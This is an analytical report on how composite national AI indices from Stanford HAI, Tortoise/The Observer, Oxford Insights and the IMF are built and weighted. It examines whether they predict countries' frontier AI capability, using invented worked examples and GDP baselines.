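# Whether composite national AI scores predict frontier capability and strategic outcomes

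## What are composite national AI scores and what do they claim to measure?

A composite national AI score is a single number that sums up where a country stands in artificial intelligence. Its makers collect statistics on areas such as research papers, private investment, supercomputers and AI laws, convert them to a common scale, take a weighted average and rank countries by the result. The technique is much older than its use on AI. In 1990, the United Nations introduced the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one figure per country.

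Four national AI scores are often cited. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The news company Tortoise Media created the Global AI Index, which has also carried The Observer's name since Tortoise bought that British newspaper in 2025. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, produces the Government AI Readiness Index, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an AI Preparedness Index. People often use these scores to predict which countries will build the most capable AI systems and gain power from them. Whether a score can help with that depends first on which indicators it combines.

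### Building a score

The makers of a composite score first choose individual statistics, called indicators, and sort them into groups called pillars. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses 42 indicators in eight pillars, including research and development, economy, infrastructure and public opinion. Three formulas describe the rest of its method.

Dollars, patents and megabits per second cannot go into one average as they are, so the first formula puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

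$$x = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values among the countries in the ranking. The bottom country gets 0, the top country gets 100, and the others fall in between in proportion. The second formula averages the scaled indicators within a pillar, each with its weight *w*:

$$p = \frac{\sum w_i x_i}{\sum w_i}$$

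The third does the same with the pillars, each with its own weight *W*, and gives the country's score:

$$V = \frac{\sum W_j p_j}{\sum W_j}$$

Sorting the countries by *V* produces the ranking.

An example index scores three invented countries on two pillars. The research pillar has weight 6 and contains two indicators, AI models released (weight 2) and AI papers (weight 1). The policy and jobs pillar has weight 4 and contains two indicators, AI laws passed and the share of job adverts that list AI skills (weight 1 each).

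| Invented figures, own calculation (raw value → scaled value) | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models released | 40 → 100 | 10 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
| AI papers | 50,000 → 50 | 80,000 → 100 | 20,000 → 0 |
| Research pillar | 83.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| AI laws passed | 2 → 0 | 4 → 25 | 10 → 100 |
| Job adverts asking for AI skills | 1.0% → 0 | 1.1% → 5 | 3.0% → 100 |
| Policy and jobs pillar | 0.0 | 15.0 | 100.0 |
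| Composite score | 50.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |

Country A's research pillar is (2 × 100 + 1 × 50) / 3 = 83.3, and its composite score is (6 × 83.3 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 50. Country C has never released a model, but it ranks second, ahead of Country B, which has released ten, because full marks in one pillar can offset zeros in another when the pillars are averaged. If the two pillars had equal weights, the same data would put C first with 50.0, followed by A with 41.7 and B with 32.5.

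An indicator's effective weight is its share of the overall score. In the example, models account for two thirds of a pillar that makes up 60% of the total, so their effective weight is 40%.

Because of the scaling, a country's score can change even when its own output doesn't. Suppose that A doubles its output to 80 models the next year and everything else stays the same. A already had the maximum for models, so its composite score stays at 50. B's ten models now scale to 12.5 instead of 25, and its composite score drops from 36 to 31. A change in this kind of score is therefore not necessarily a change in capability. The score measures a country's position relative to the group in one year, and the leader's progress shows up mostly as a decline in other countries' scores.

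### Where judgement comes in

The formulas are simple, and the makers' discretion lies in choosing the indicators. Stanford mainly uses statistics about AI itself. Fattorini and colleagues point out that the Global AI Index also counts broader ones, such as total public spending on research and development. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* goes furthest in using broad statistics. Its documentation lists fixed telephone lines, postal reliability and tariff rates among its indicators, and only one indicator directly concerns AI research.

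The next choice is how to set the weights. At Stanford, four senior members of the team independently assigned weights from 0 to 10, and the team used the median as the default. They judged education and responsible AI to be relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. A Stanford weight therefore reflects both how much a topic matters and how good the statistics on it are. Visitors to the website can change the weights to make their own ranking, but newspapers print the one based on the defaults.

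The IMF takes a simple average of the indicators within each pillar and then of the four pillars, so an indicator counts for less when its pillar contains more of them. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, each with an effective weight of 2.5% of the total score, while regulation and ethics has two, each with 12.5% (own calculation from the IMF's list). Survey respondents' views of how well a country's laws adapt to digital business therefore count five times as much as the number of people online. The IMF also tested principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how the indicators vary together, and reports equivalent results.

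The indices treat missing data differently. Where a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford fills in the median of all countries for that year. The IMF leaves a pillar blank if a country has less than a quarter of the data for it, and then withholds the overall score too. Since a revision in December 2024, this rule has left Taiwan without an overall score, although, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

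Measuring per person instead of in total shifts the advantage from large countries to small ones. In Stanford's rankings on 2023 data, the United States comes first in absolute terms and Luxembourg comes first per person. Tortoise combined both measures into one score. Its 2024 announcement, carried by SecurityInformed, distinguishes a country's total AI capacity ("scale") from its capacity relative to population and economy ("intensity").

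Two indices that scored the United States and China for 2024 suggest how much this discretion can affect a result. The official Chinese index, produced by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China with Peking University, scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that it put the American lead over China at 19.96 points. Stanford's scores, reported in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, are 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, a lead of 41.65 points (own subtraction). Both indices put the United States ahead, but Stanford's gap is about twice as large. Points on one index do not convert into points on another, so part of the difference may mean little. Still, a claim that one country is "far ahead" or "close behind" should name the index it is based on.

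Below the top places, even the order of countries can change easily. In Stanford's ranking for 2023, about nine points separated third place from tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in weighting can considerably change the ranks of countries with similar scores. They add that an unusual value in one year can move a country away from its normal position, and they plan to offer averages over three or five years.

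### Four rankings with four different objects

| Ranking | Maker | Latest edition | Countries | Indicators | Stated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | November 2025, data to 2024 | 36 | 42 in the 2024 edition, since streamlined | "Vibrancy": activity, development and impact of AI |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media and The Observer | 2025 | 93 | 108 | National AI capacity |
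| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2025 | 195 | 69 | Governments' readiness to use AI |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 data, revised December 2024 | 174 | 29 | Economies' preparedness to adopt AI |

The IMF is the most explicit about what its index is not for. It says in its note that the focus is on preparedness for adoption "rather than on invention leadership", which makes it possible to compare 174 very different economies. It also tells readers to use the index to find areas for improvement and not to rank countries, because several indicators rest on people's perceptions. "Several" understates their weight, which is about 46% of the score with the four pillars weighted equally (own calculation, (2/10 + 1/6 + 2/2 + 5/11) / 4). By the IMF's own labels, perception surveys supply two of the ten indicators for digital infrastructure, one of the six for innovation,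 both of those for regulation and five of the eleven for human capital: graduates' skills, wage flexibility, the link between pay and productivity, labour mobility and labour market policies. (The IMF labels its indicator of digital skills as hard data.)

Oxford Insights also assesses readiness, specifically that of governments. Its 2025 index has six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The stated purpose is to help governments that want to use AI in their decisions, policy-making and public services. A state could score very well on most of these pillars with AI systems it bought abroad.

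It is harder to say what Stanford's index measures. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as "the level of activity, development, and impact of AI technologies within a country". The indicators cover activity well but impact rather thinly. For instance, the team wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI but left it out because the available surveys covered too few countries. Most of the paper describes the present state of national AI sectors. It comes closest to a prediction in its innovation sub-index, which it presents as a measure of "innovation potential" and a guide to which countries have the infrastructure "to support future progress", but it specifies no date or outcome.

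Tortoise's term, "capacity", is broader still. Raconteur, a business magazine, describes it as a country's ability to contribute to the global AI boom and to capitalise on it. A country may well have one of these abilities without the other. The Observer's 2025 edition of the index keeps the three pillars (implementation, innovation and investment) and seven sub-pillars, and draws on 24 public and private sources, according to Taiwan News. WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology trade associations, launched a separate index, also called the "Global AI Index", in September 2026, with 83 indicators for 105 economies.

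Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts AI indices by whether they measure the supply of AI, the demand for it, or both. Stanford's tool falls under supply, the Oxford Insights and IMF indices under demand, and the Global AI Index under both. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices were therefore not designed to predict who will build the best models, and their makers would not count it as a failure if they did so badly. If they do predict it well, the most likely reason is that rich, well-run countries do well on most things.

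All four describe a past year, and the age of the data varies. In its April 2026 report, Stanford HAI promised to update the Vibrancy Tool by the end of the year, but no update had appeared by 5 December 2026. The latest edition is still *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), released on 24 November 2025 with data through 2024. Someone who uses the ranking to see who leads in AI today is therefore relying on data that is nearly two years old, and developers release several generations of models in that time.

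### Standings in a race

News coverage leaves out most of this. When Stanford's 2025 scores circulated that December, LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported that India had become the world's third most competitive country in AI and was playing a key role in the "global AI race". Stanford's term was "vibrancy", and India had scored 21.59 against America's 78.6. Policy researchers use the ranks too. Chatham House, the London think tank, listed countries in a table with their ranks in the 2024 Global AI Index, and put the United States and China under the heading "AI superpowers".

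The makers' own publicity, not just press coverage, encourages this reading. Stanford HAI announced its 2024 edition in *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), an article with a section headed "China in Second, But Falling Behind". Alexi Mostrous, an editor at Tortoise, said the 2024 Global AI Index "shows who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why". The careful definitions are in the methodology papers, which far fewer people read. Of the four makers, the IMF is least to blame when others misuse its score, because its warning is in the same short note as the description of the index.

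At least once, the press presented an index as a forecast. Tortoise published the first Global AI Index, covering 54 countries, in December 2019. Zhang reported in *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* that China, at its current growth, would pass the United States in five to ten years. The Star (2019) ran the same story in Malaysia on 6 December. Counted from that week, the forecast covers December 2024 to December 2029. Most claims of this kind are less specific about timing, but "overtake" could mean a higher score on the index, better AI models or greater national power, and a country could achieve one without the others.

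## What would count as a successful prediction?

An analyst can't judge the 2019 forecast about China right or wrong without first choosing one meaning of "overtake", and the scores have the same problem. To test a score as a forecast, the analyst has to name a later fact to check it against (the criterion), confirm that the score was published before that fact, and compare it with a simpler predictor (the baseline), such as a list of countries by GDP. If GDP agrees with the criterion just as well, the score was of no use as a forecast.

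### What validation normally involves

Predictive validity is how well a score agrees with a criterion measured later. It is easy to confuse with two weaker properties. A score has content validity if its indicators cover what it claims to measure, and concurrent validity if it agrees with other facts from the same date. A score with both could still forecast poorly, for instance because the leading country is about to fall behind.

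The standard manual for composite scores, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008), advises deciding early whether an index measures inputs or outputs. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products but not research spending. A forecaster might well prefer inputs, because spending and talent come before results. An index that measures current performance poorly could therefore still be a good predictor of future performance.

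Another step is to test robustness by changing the weights, the scaling or the treatment of missing data and measuring how far the ranks move. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, did this with the weights of Tortoise's 2023 Global AI Index. They found that some of its seven sub-pillars overlap, so adding them up partly counts the same thing twice. They then drew many random sets of weights and calculated how probable each rank was for each country. Such tests are useful, but they only show how much the ranks depend on the way the index is built. A ranking could stay the same under every change of weights and still be wrong about who builds good models. The OECD says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite.

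The ninth step comes closest to a real test. Makers should compare their composite with a well-known, measurable fact that ought to go with it. For example, a good score for business environment should go with more new firms. The handbook's worked case plots the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index against GDP per capita in OECD countries. The two share about 47% of their variation, with Norway (rich from oil) and South Korea as outliers. If the composite contains GDP, the analyst must remove it before correlating the two. Because the choice of weights can raise or lower the correlation, a test of a published ranking should keep the published weights.

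The first warning also applies to AI. Stanford's index includes the number of notable models each country produced, so any agreement between the index and a tally of models from the same year would be partly circular.

National AI scores follow a handbook that was not written for forecasting. None of its ten steps requires a comparison with later facts. It also leaves out "composite leading indicators", which economists use to follow and forecast business cycles, because they rest on quite different statistical methods.

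No published study appears to have checked any of the four main rankings against the performance of countries' best models in a later year. Fattorini and colleagues cite the OECD's guidance and say their approach includes thorough robustness checks, but in the main text of their paper they report no results from those checks and no comparison with later outcomes.

### Measuring frontier capability

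Frontier capability is how well a country's best AI models perform compared with the best in the world on the same date. There are at least four ways to measure it.

Blind user-preference ratings come from websites where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The sites convert the votes into ratings like those in chess. On the usual scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% (own calculation, 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400))). These ratings cover many models and change quickly. But people can only vote on what they can judge in a minute or two, and they may prefer a pleasantly written answer to one with a correct proof.

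Aggregate benchmark indices average a model's results on fixed tests in subjects such as coding, science and mathematics. They are more demanding, but each is itself a composite with chosen weights. Developers can also train models to do well on well-known tests. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the measured gap between countries shrinks even if the actual gap has not.

Government evaluations can cover abilities that public tests tend to avoid, such as hacking. But these evaluations include few models, and governments publish them irregularly and may release only part of the results. A government that tests a rival country's model also has a stake in the result.

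The last option is to count how many months a country is behind the leader. This is the time between the release of the country's best model and the release of the first model anywhere to reach the same level. A gap of eight months is easier to understand than a gap of 40 points. However, the result depends on the test used and on release dates, so a laboratory that holds back a finished model for half a year looks half a year slower. The gap can't be calculated for a country with no comparable model.

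All four criteria miss models that laboratories do not release. They also need a rule for assigning laboratories to countries. Fattorini and colleagues mention DeepMind as one of Britain's strengths, but note that it is a subsidiary of Google, which they list among America's. If DeepMind counts as American, Britain may have no frontier laboratory. It is best to choose the criterion and the nationality rule before looking at the results, because four criteria and two rules give a ranking eight chances to appear successful.

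### Strategic outcomes

A strategic outcome is a later gain or loss in national power in which AI plays a part. Power has no unit of measurement, and it is often unclear when a gain took place. For example, a government may be able to block chip exports for years before it does so. The gain could date from the year it acquired that ability, the day it announced controls, or the day its rival ran short of chips. Military uses of AI are often secret, and if a capability deters an attack, there is no event to record.

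A match between countries' AI index scores and their gains in influence would be weak evidence that the index had captured anything about AI, because rich states score well on these indices and would probably gain influence anyway. The OECD points out a similar problem with its own example, which can't show whether technology made countries rich or rich countries bought more technology.

It is more practical to test a score against narrower, dated facts than against "power" itself. Examples include whether one country cut off another's chip supply, when an army put an AI system into service, and what share of firms use AI. Each fact covers only part of what "power" means, and a score may predict one but not the others.

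### The GDP baseline

Stanford's ranking for 2023 put the United States first and China second. The chance of picking those two in the right order at random from 36 countries is 1 in 1,260 (own calculation, 36 × 35), but a ranking by GDP at market exchange rates has the same top two. Naming them correctly is therefore not evidence that a composite score predicts better than GDP.

Further down the list, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *d* for the difference between a country's two ranks and *n* for the number of countries, and provided that there are no ties, it is

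$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here are ten invented countries, with their models ranked a year after the score came out.

| Invented country | GDP rank | Score rank | Later model rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| I | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| J | 10 | 9 | 10 |

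The squared differences between the score ranks and the model ranks add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/990 = 0.89 (this and the other figures for the example were calculated for this report). That is high, but GDP's correlation with the model ranks is higher, at 0.93. The score departs from the GDP order for three pairs of countries (C and D, F and G, I and J), and each time the order of their models matches GDP. Neither GDP nor the score predicted the only surprise, H, a smaller economy that builds the fifth-best models.

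A partial correlation makes this precise. It measures how well the score (*s*) goes with model performance (*m*) after removing what GDP (*g*) accounts for in both:

$$\rho_{sm \cdot g} = \frac{\rho_{sm} - \rho_{sg}\,\rho_{gm}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sg}^2)(1-\rho_{gm}^2)}}$$

The score's correlation with GDP is 0.96, and the result is −0.03, which is practically nothing. Now take a different invented score that ranks the countries C, D, A, B, H, E, F, G, J, I. It muddles the top four but has H in fifth place. Its correlation with the models is also 0.89, yet its partial correlation is 0.61. (With only ten countries, that would still be shaky evidence.)

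In real country data, too, a strong correlation can shrink after adjusting for income. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 work tasks existing technology could take over in each of 124 economies. The correlation between the role of AI in those tasks and the IMF's preparedness index is 0.90, but it falls to 0.42 after controlling for GDP per capita. The share of tasks open to automation has a correlation of 0.89 with countries' rank in ChatGPT use, but only 0.16 after adjusting for income, internet use and region.

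Garg and colleagues also put their scores through a harder test. They predicted the share of firms using AI in each of 23 European countries, using a model fitted to the other 22. Adding their score to a baseline that already included AI preparedness cut the typical error from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points, and the error fell in 19 of the 23 countries. This test covers prediction across countries but not over time, and the scores are their own rather than a national ranking. Still, a national AI score should have to pass this kind of test.

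*Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) treats the IMF index as an outcome to explain rather than a predictor. It uses each country's economic complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are, to predict a baseline score, then looks for countries that score higher. Of 67 historical, political and economic variables, those associated with a high IMF score in 2023 include life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960, so much of what the index measures seems to be long-standing advantage.

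The right baseline depends on what the score is meant to predict. Total GDP is the natural choice for frontier capability because training a frontier model has a large fixed cost. GDP per person suits adoption, though perhaps only over part of the income range. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that GDP per person explains uneven adoption worldwide well, with 1% higher GDP per person associated with 0.7% more use of its AI model Claude per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, argues from the same data that GDP per person does not explain adoption well among middle-income countries. A composite score might therefore add little across the whole world but still be informative within one income group, so it is worth testing both.

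An even tougher baseline for frontier capability is to assume that countries will rank in the same order next year as this year. Anyone can read this year's order from a current table of models. A composite score can beat this baseline only if it correctly predicts a change in the order.

### Ties at zero

The ten invented countries all had models to compare. In reality most countries have no frontier model, which limits the rank correlation that even a perfect forecast can reach. Suppose that three of 36 countries have one and the other 33 don't. Those 33 tie, and the usual procedure gives each of them the average of places 4 to 36, which is 20. A score that puts the right three countries on top, in the right order, is then a perfect forecast, but its rank correlation is only 0.48 because it gives the 33 tied countries separate places. A score that drops the third country to twelfth place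 still gets 0.40 (own calculations, using the version of the formula for ties). Changing the order of the 33 within a score doesn't affect its correlation.

It is more informative to ask two separate questions. The first is whether the score distinguishes countries that have a frontier laboratory from those that don't. An analyst can check this by counting misses and false alarms. If the ranking is meant to show who will build the best models, a country that ranks fifth but has no such laboratory is a false alarm. The second question is whether the score puts the successful countries in the right order. With three of them, a random guess is right one time in six, so the evidence on this will stay thin as long as only a handful of countries are at the frontier.

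### Data year and publication date

Stanford's November 2024 ranking uses data from 2023. A model released in May 2024 came out between the two. If the ranking is consistent with that release, the data may have contained an early signal, but no reader could have used the ranking to predict the model. This edition can only count as a forecast of events after its publication.

Stanford's tool also gives scores for earlier years, back to 2017, but these contain hindsight because the team behind the 2024 edition chose its indicators and weights knowing what had mattered since. Four of the 42 indicators, for example, concern foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which hardly anyone was counting in 2017. A clean test of whether scores from 2018 predict the models of 2023 therefore has to use each ranking as its makers first published it.

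## How much of a score reflects the ability to build frontier models?

Stanford's ranking is the easiest to audit, because Fattorini and colleagues list every default weight of the 2024 edition in an appendix. About 5% of the score comes from counting AI models. Roughly 60% comes from things that may help a country build them or tend to accompany them, such as investment, research papers and supercomputers. The remaining 35% comes from policy, public opinion, education, diversity, research on responsible AI, and internet speed (own calculation). The sorting takes some judgement, and education's 5.7% could move to the middle group if degree courses are treated as an input to frontier models, but no reasonable sorting makes the 5% much larger.

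### The weights multiplied out

Written as a formula, an indicator's effective weight is

$$e_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum w} \times \frac{W_j}{\sum W}$$

Having a national AI strategy makes up 4.40% of the total weight in Stanford's score (10/26 × 4/35). The policy and governance pillar has a weight of 4, out of a total of 35 across the eight pillars. Within that pillar, a national strategy has a weight of 10, AI laws passed 10, and mentions of AI in legislative proceedings 6, for a total of 26.

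| Indicator (own calculation from Stanford's 2024 weights) | Share of pillar | Pillar's share of total | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations (four indicators) | 29/70 | 10/35 | 11.84% |
| AI projects on GitHub and their stars (two indicators) | 15/70 | 10/35 | 6.12% |
| Social media posts about AI (three indicators) | 23/23 | 2/35 | 5.71% |
| Listed supercomputer capacity | 10/37 | 6/35 | 4.63% |
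| National AI strategy | 10/26 | 4/35 | 4.40% |
| AI laws passed | 10/26 | 4/35 | 4.40% |
| Internet speed | 8/37 | 6/35 | 3.71% |
| Notable machine learning models | 9/70 | 10/35 | 3.67% |
| Private investment in AI | 10/63 | 8/35 | 3.63% |
| AI patents granted | 8/70 | 10/35 | 3.27% |
| Foundation models | 3/70 | 10/35 | 1.22% |

Foundation models have about a quarter of the weight of a national AI strategy. Fattorini and colleagues explain that they held the weight for foundation models down to 3 because the data come mostly from English-language sources and omit models from some countries. As a result, one of the indicators closest to frontier capability hardly affects the score, which makes the score less useful for forecasting.

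The 2023 ranking differs slightly from the table and used only 38 of the 42 indicators. Three have a weight of zero because too few countries had data for them. A fourth, semiconductor exports, had no 2023 figures for any country, so the tool drops it and shares its weight among the others. If that weight stays within the infrastructure pillar, as the formula implies, the divisor falls from 37 to 27, which raises supercomputer capacity to 6.35% and internet speed to 5.08% (own calculation). A country's median download speed would then count for over a third more than its notable models.

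### What a strategy is worth in models

After scaling, the strategy indicator is 100 for a country with a strategy and 0 for a country without one, so adopting a strategy adds the full 4.40 points whatever the document contains.

The notable-models indicator works differently because the leading country's count sets the scale. The United States produced 61 notable models in 2023 and China produced 15. If the lowest country produced none, China's scaled value is 15/61 × 100 = 24.6, which adds 24.6 × 3.67% = 0.90 points to its score (own calculation). The tool's data support the assumption of zero. Another indicator measures the balance between universities and companies among each country's notable models, so it can't be calculated for a country that has none. It covers only 33% of the 36 countries, while the plain count covers all of them, so the other 24 almost certainly had no notable model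 in 2023.

Each notable model therefore added 0.06 points, and America's 61 models together added 3.67. A first national strategy added more than that. If the busiest legislature passed five AI laws in a year, each law added 0.88 points, about as much as China's 15 models. The count treats all AI laws equally, so a ban on an AI application adds as much as a subsidy for computing.

These amounts matter more in the middle of the table than at the top. France came sixth in 2023 with 22.54 points. Without the points for having a strategy, it would have had 18.14 and fallen just behind Singapore, which was tenth with 18.15 (own calculation). The United States led China by 29.89 points, of which notable models account for 2.77, or 9%. Private investment, $67.22 billion against $7.76 billion, accounts for about 3.2 points if the lowest country had almost none. China granted nearly three times as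 many patents as the United States, which reduced the American lead by roughly 2 points and offset most of its advantage in models (own calculations).

An indicator with a large weight can still have little influence on the ranking. If almost every country has a strategy, the indicator only lowers the relative position of the few that don't. If all 36 countries had one, the maximum and minimum would be equal, the scaling formula would divide by zero, and Stanford would have to drop the indicator or grade strategies by their content. The count of notable models has a similar limitation. It separates the United States from everyone else, but a country with five models, and so an AI laboratory of some note, gets only 0.30 points more than a country with none.

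### What the indicators miss

Computing power is probably the most important input the index tries to measure, but the index uses a poor proxy for it. Both supercomputer indicators come from the Top500, a public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners submit results on a standard linear algebra test. Companies that train frontier models mostly don't submit their clusters, so most of those clusters add nothing to their country's score. The test also rewards high-precision arithmetic, which matters for weather and physics simulations but much less for training AI. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the infrastructure pillar lacks data on data centres, and give this as a reason for setting the pillar's weight at 6.

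The tool fills gaps in the data with the median, which inflates the scores of countries that have no supercomputers or foundation models. Supercomputer figures exist for 27 of the 36 countries (75%). A country that is absent from the Top500 because it has no such machine would therefore score higher than almost half of the countries that have one. The same applies to foundation models, where the tool has data for 15 countries and gives the other 21 the median (own calculations from the coverage rates). The effect is probably only a few points, because the leaders' totals stretch the scale.

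Other indices measure the ability to build frontier models more directly. 刘 reports that the official Chinese index counts each country's stock of AI computing power, and one of the index's researchers says China still has less than the United States.

The 2024 edition has no measure of model quality. On the list of notable models, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the best model in the world counts the same as any other. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) does track quality, using ratings from Arena, a blind-voting website. It puts the best American model at 1,503 and the best Chinese one at 1,464. On the usual scale, that lead means winning about 56% of votes (own calculation). These ratings are from a different year than the 2023 count of 61 American models to 15 Chinese ones, so they don't contradict it. They show that a country can be far behind in the number of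 models but close in the quality of its best one, which is what frontier capability depends on.

Algorithmic skill, meaning the ability to get a better model out of the same computing power, is harder to measure. The closest measure in the 2024 edition is the 11.8% for papers and citations. Large research communities do well on these counts. China led the world in both journal and conference papers in 2023, while India came first in conference citations. A laboratory that keeps its best training method secret gets no credit for it. Huang Qi, the party secretary of the institute behind the Chinese index, offers a more direct measure, which divides a model's score on an intelligence index by the computing power used to train it. Liu reports that, by this ratio, representative Chinese models are on average 30.4% more efficient than leading American ones. But the ratio favors smaller models,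 because test scores usually rise more slowly as computing power grows. A laboratory that uses ten times as much computing power to build the best model will look inefficient even if its methods are excellent.

Stanford uses only public data, so its score leaves out secret work, such as military projects and models that companies keep for their own use. This affects some countries more than others. In the report on the Oxford Insights index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) rank China eighth but write that this probably understates its true capabilities, because its government discloses little about its AI projects and outsiders have limited access to data on how the country uses AI.

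### Strategy and regulation in the other rankings

Stanford weights government policy less heavily than rival indices appear to. The policy and governance pillar makes up 11.4% of the score, or 17.1% when combined with public opinion.

Two of the seven sub-pillars in the Observer's index are in this area. The page for the fourth edition of the *Global AI Index*, published when the index was at Tortoise, defines "operating environment" as the regulatory context and public opinion, and "government strategy" as the depth of a government's commitment to AI. Together they would make up 28.6% of the score if all seven sub-pillars had equal weight, or 27.8% if the three pillars had equal weight and each was divided equally (own calculations). These figures are only illustrative, and unequal weights could make the real share much smaller. The strategy sub-pillar is arguably better than Stanford's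 yes-or-no measure. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*, it covers planned spending on things such as training and research infrastructure, which could at least pay for something a laboratory needs. But planned spending doesn't show that a country has laboratories, and Saudi Arabia has come first on this sub-pillar.

Oxford Insights gives policy the most weight. Its older method, which UCLA's *Data Critique* describes, averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into the total, all with equal weights. "Vision", the dimension for national AI strategies, was one of four in the government pillar, so it made up 1/4 × 1/3 = 8.3% of the total, nearly twice the share Stanford gives a strategy (own calculation). In the 2025 edition, two of the six pillars, policy capacity and governance, cover what governments plan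 and regulate, and they make up a third of the score if the pillars still count equally. Another pillar, public sector adoption, is also about government.

Oxford Insights' index should reward policy, given its purpose. Iida and colleagues call their framework "normative" because it collects what governments ought to think about in order to benefit the public. The 2025 edition also changed the question from how ready a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI for the public's benefit. Someone using the index to forecast which countries can build frontier models would want to remove most of the policy measures.

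### The 2025 revision

Stanford has since rebuilt its index with fewer indicators. AffairsCloud's *Stanford’s Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* reports that the index went from 42 indicators to 23 and from eight pillars to seven, with education and diversity merged into a new talent pillar. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* gives the same numbers and adds that the 23 indicators are more comparable between countries. Policy and governance, public opinion and responsible AI each still have their own pillar.

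With fewer indicators, the average effective weight of each has risen from 2.6% (100/39, excluding the three with zero weight) to 4.3% (100/23). Scores in the middle of the table have also moved closer together. South Korea, in fourth place with 17.24 points, is only 1.68 points ahead of Canada, in tenth with 15.56 (own calculations), so one indicator of average weight could reverse the order of the seven countries in that range.

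India's ranking shows how much a change in method alone can move a country. The 2024 edition ranked India fourth for 2023. According to AffairsCloud, the 2025 edition ranks it seventh for that year and third for 2024. If AffairsCloud is right, the change in method lowered India's 2023 rank by three places, and much of the celebrated rise from seventh to third is measured from a rank that Stanford had not given India at the time. Comparing scores across the two editions is just as unsafe. Britain scored 27.21 for 2023 in the old edition and 16.64 for 2024 in the new one, and the two totals don't show how much of the drop is due to Britain and how much to the formula.

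Fewer, more comparable indicators probably make the score better for comparing countries today. Whether they also make it a better guide to the ability to build frontier models depends on which indicators Stanford removed and how it weighted the rest, neither of which can be inferred from the count of 23.

### An earlier critique of the proxies

Chatham House raised several of these problems in a 2023 analysis of the idea of an AI race. It argued that "readiness" and "capacity" are ambiguous, so each index uses different proxies for them. Its main example was Oxford Insights, which it said ranked countries on only ten equally weighted indicators, with an AI strategy counting as much as the rate of internet use. The "ten indicators" were probably the index's ten dimensions, since Fattorini and colleagues list 39 indicators in ten dimensions. The current edition has 69 indicators, so that part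 of the criticism is out of date. The comparison between a strategy and internet use fits Stanford's 2024 edition fairly well, which gives a strategy 4.40% of the weight and internet speed 3.71%.

Chatham House also pointed out that Stanford and Tortoise relied on LinkedIn users' descriptions of their own skills, which some exaggerate, and that LinkedIn is more popular in some regions than others. Stanford's 2024 edition still uses LinkedIn data for five indicators, which make up 10.5% of the total weight (own calculation). None of the five covers more than 69% of the countries. Stanford reduced the weights of four for that reason, and also counted the poor coverage against the diversity pillar, whose only indicator is the fifth.

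Chatham House also objected to counts that give unlike things equal weight, such as counting a leading research university and a small venture each as one "AI player". The number of GitHub projects, which makes up 2.9% of Stanford's score, has this fault. The number of stars that users give to projects they like, worth another 3.3%, partly corrects it. The warning that citation data under-represent researchers in the Global South applies to a further 6.1% of the score (own calculations). Chatham House criticised Stanford's use of a McKinsey survey of executives to measure adoption, but this objection no longer applies to the Vibrancy Tool, because the 2024 edition has no indicator for adoption by businesses.

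Chatham House wrote that rising in the rankings had become a matter of policy for many states. A government with that aim will look for the cheapest way to gain points, and a strategy document costs far less than a laboratory. If governments adopt strategies partly to improve their rank, a strategy becomes a weaker sign of serious intent the longer indices award points for it.

### The makers' defence

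The web page for Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* gives Stanford's standard reply to objections about weights, which is that users are welcome to set their own. An earlier version had no overall ranking. In its introduction, which Roger Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* appears to reproduce, Stanford called single rankings "notoriously tricky" and said it was more responsible to let readers choose the settings.

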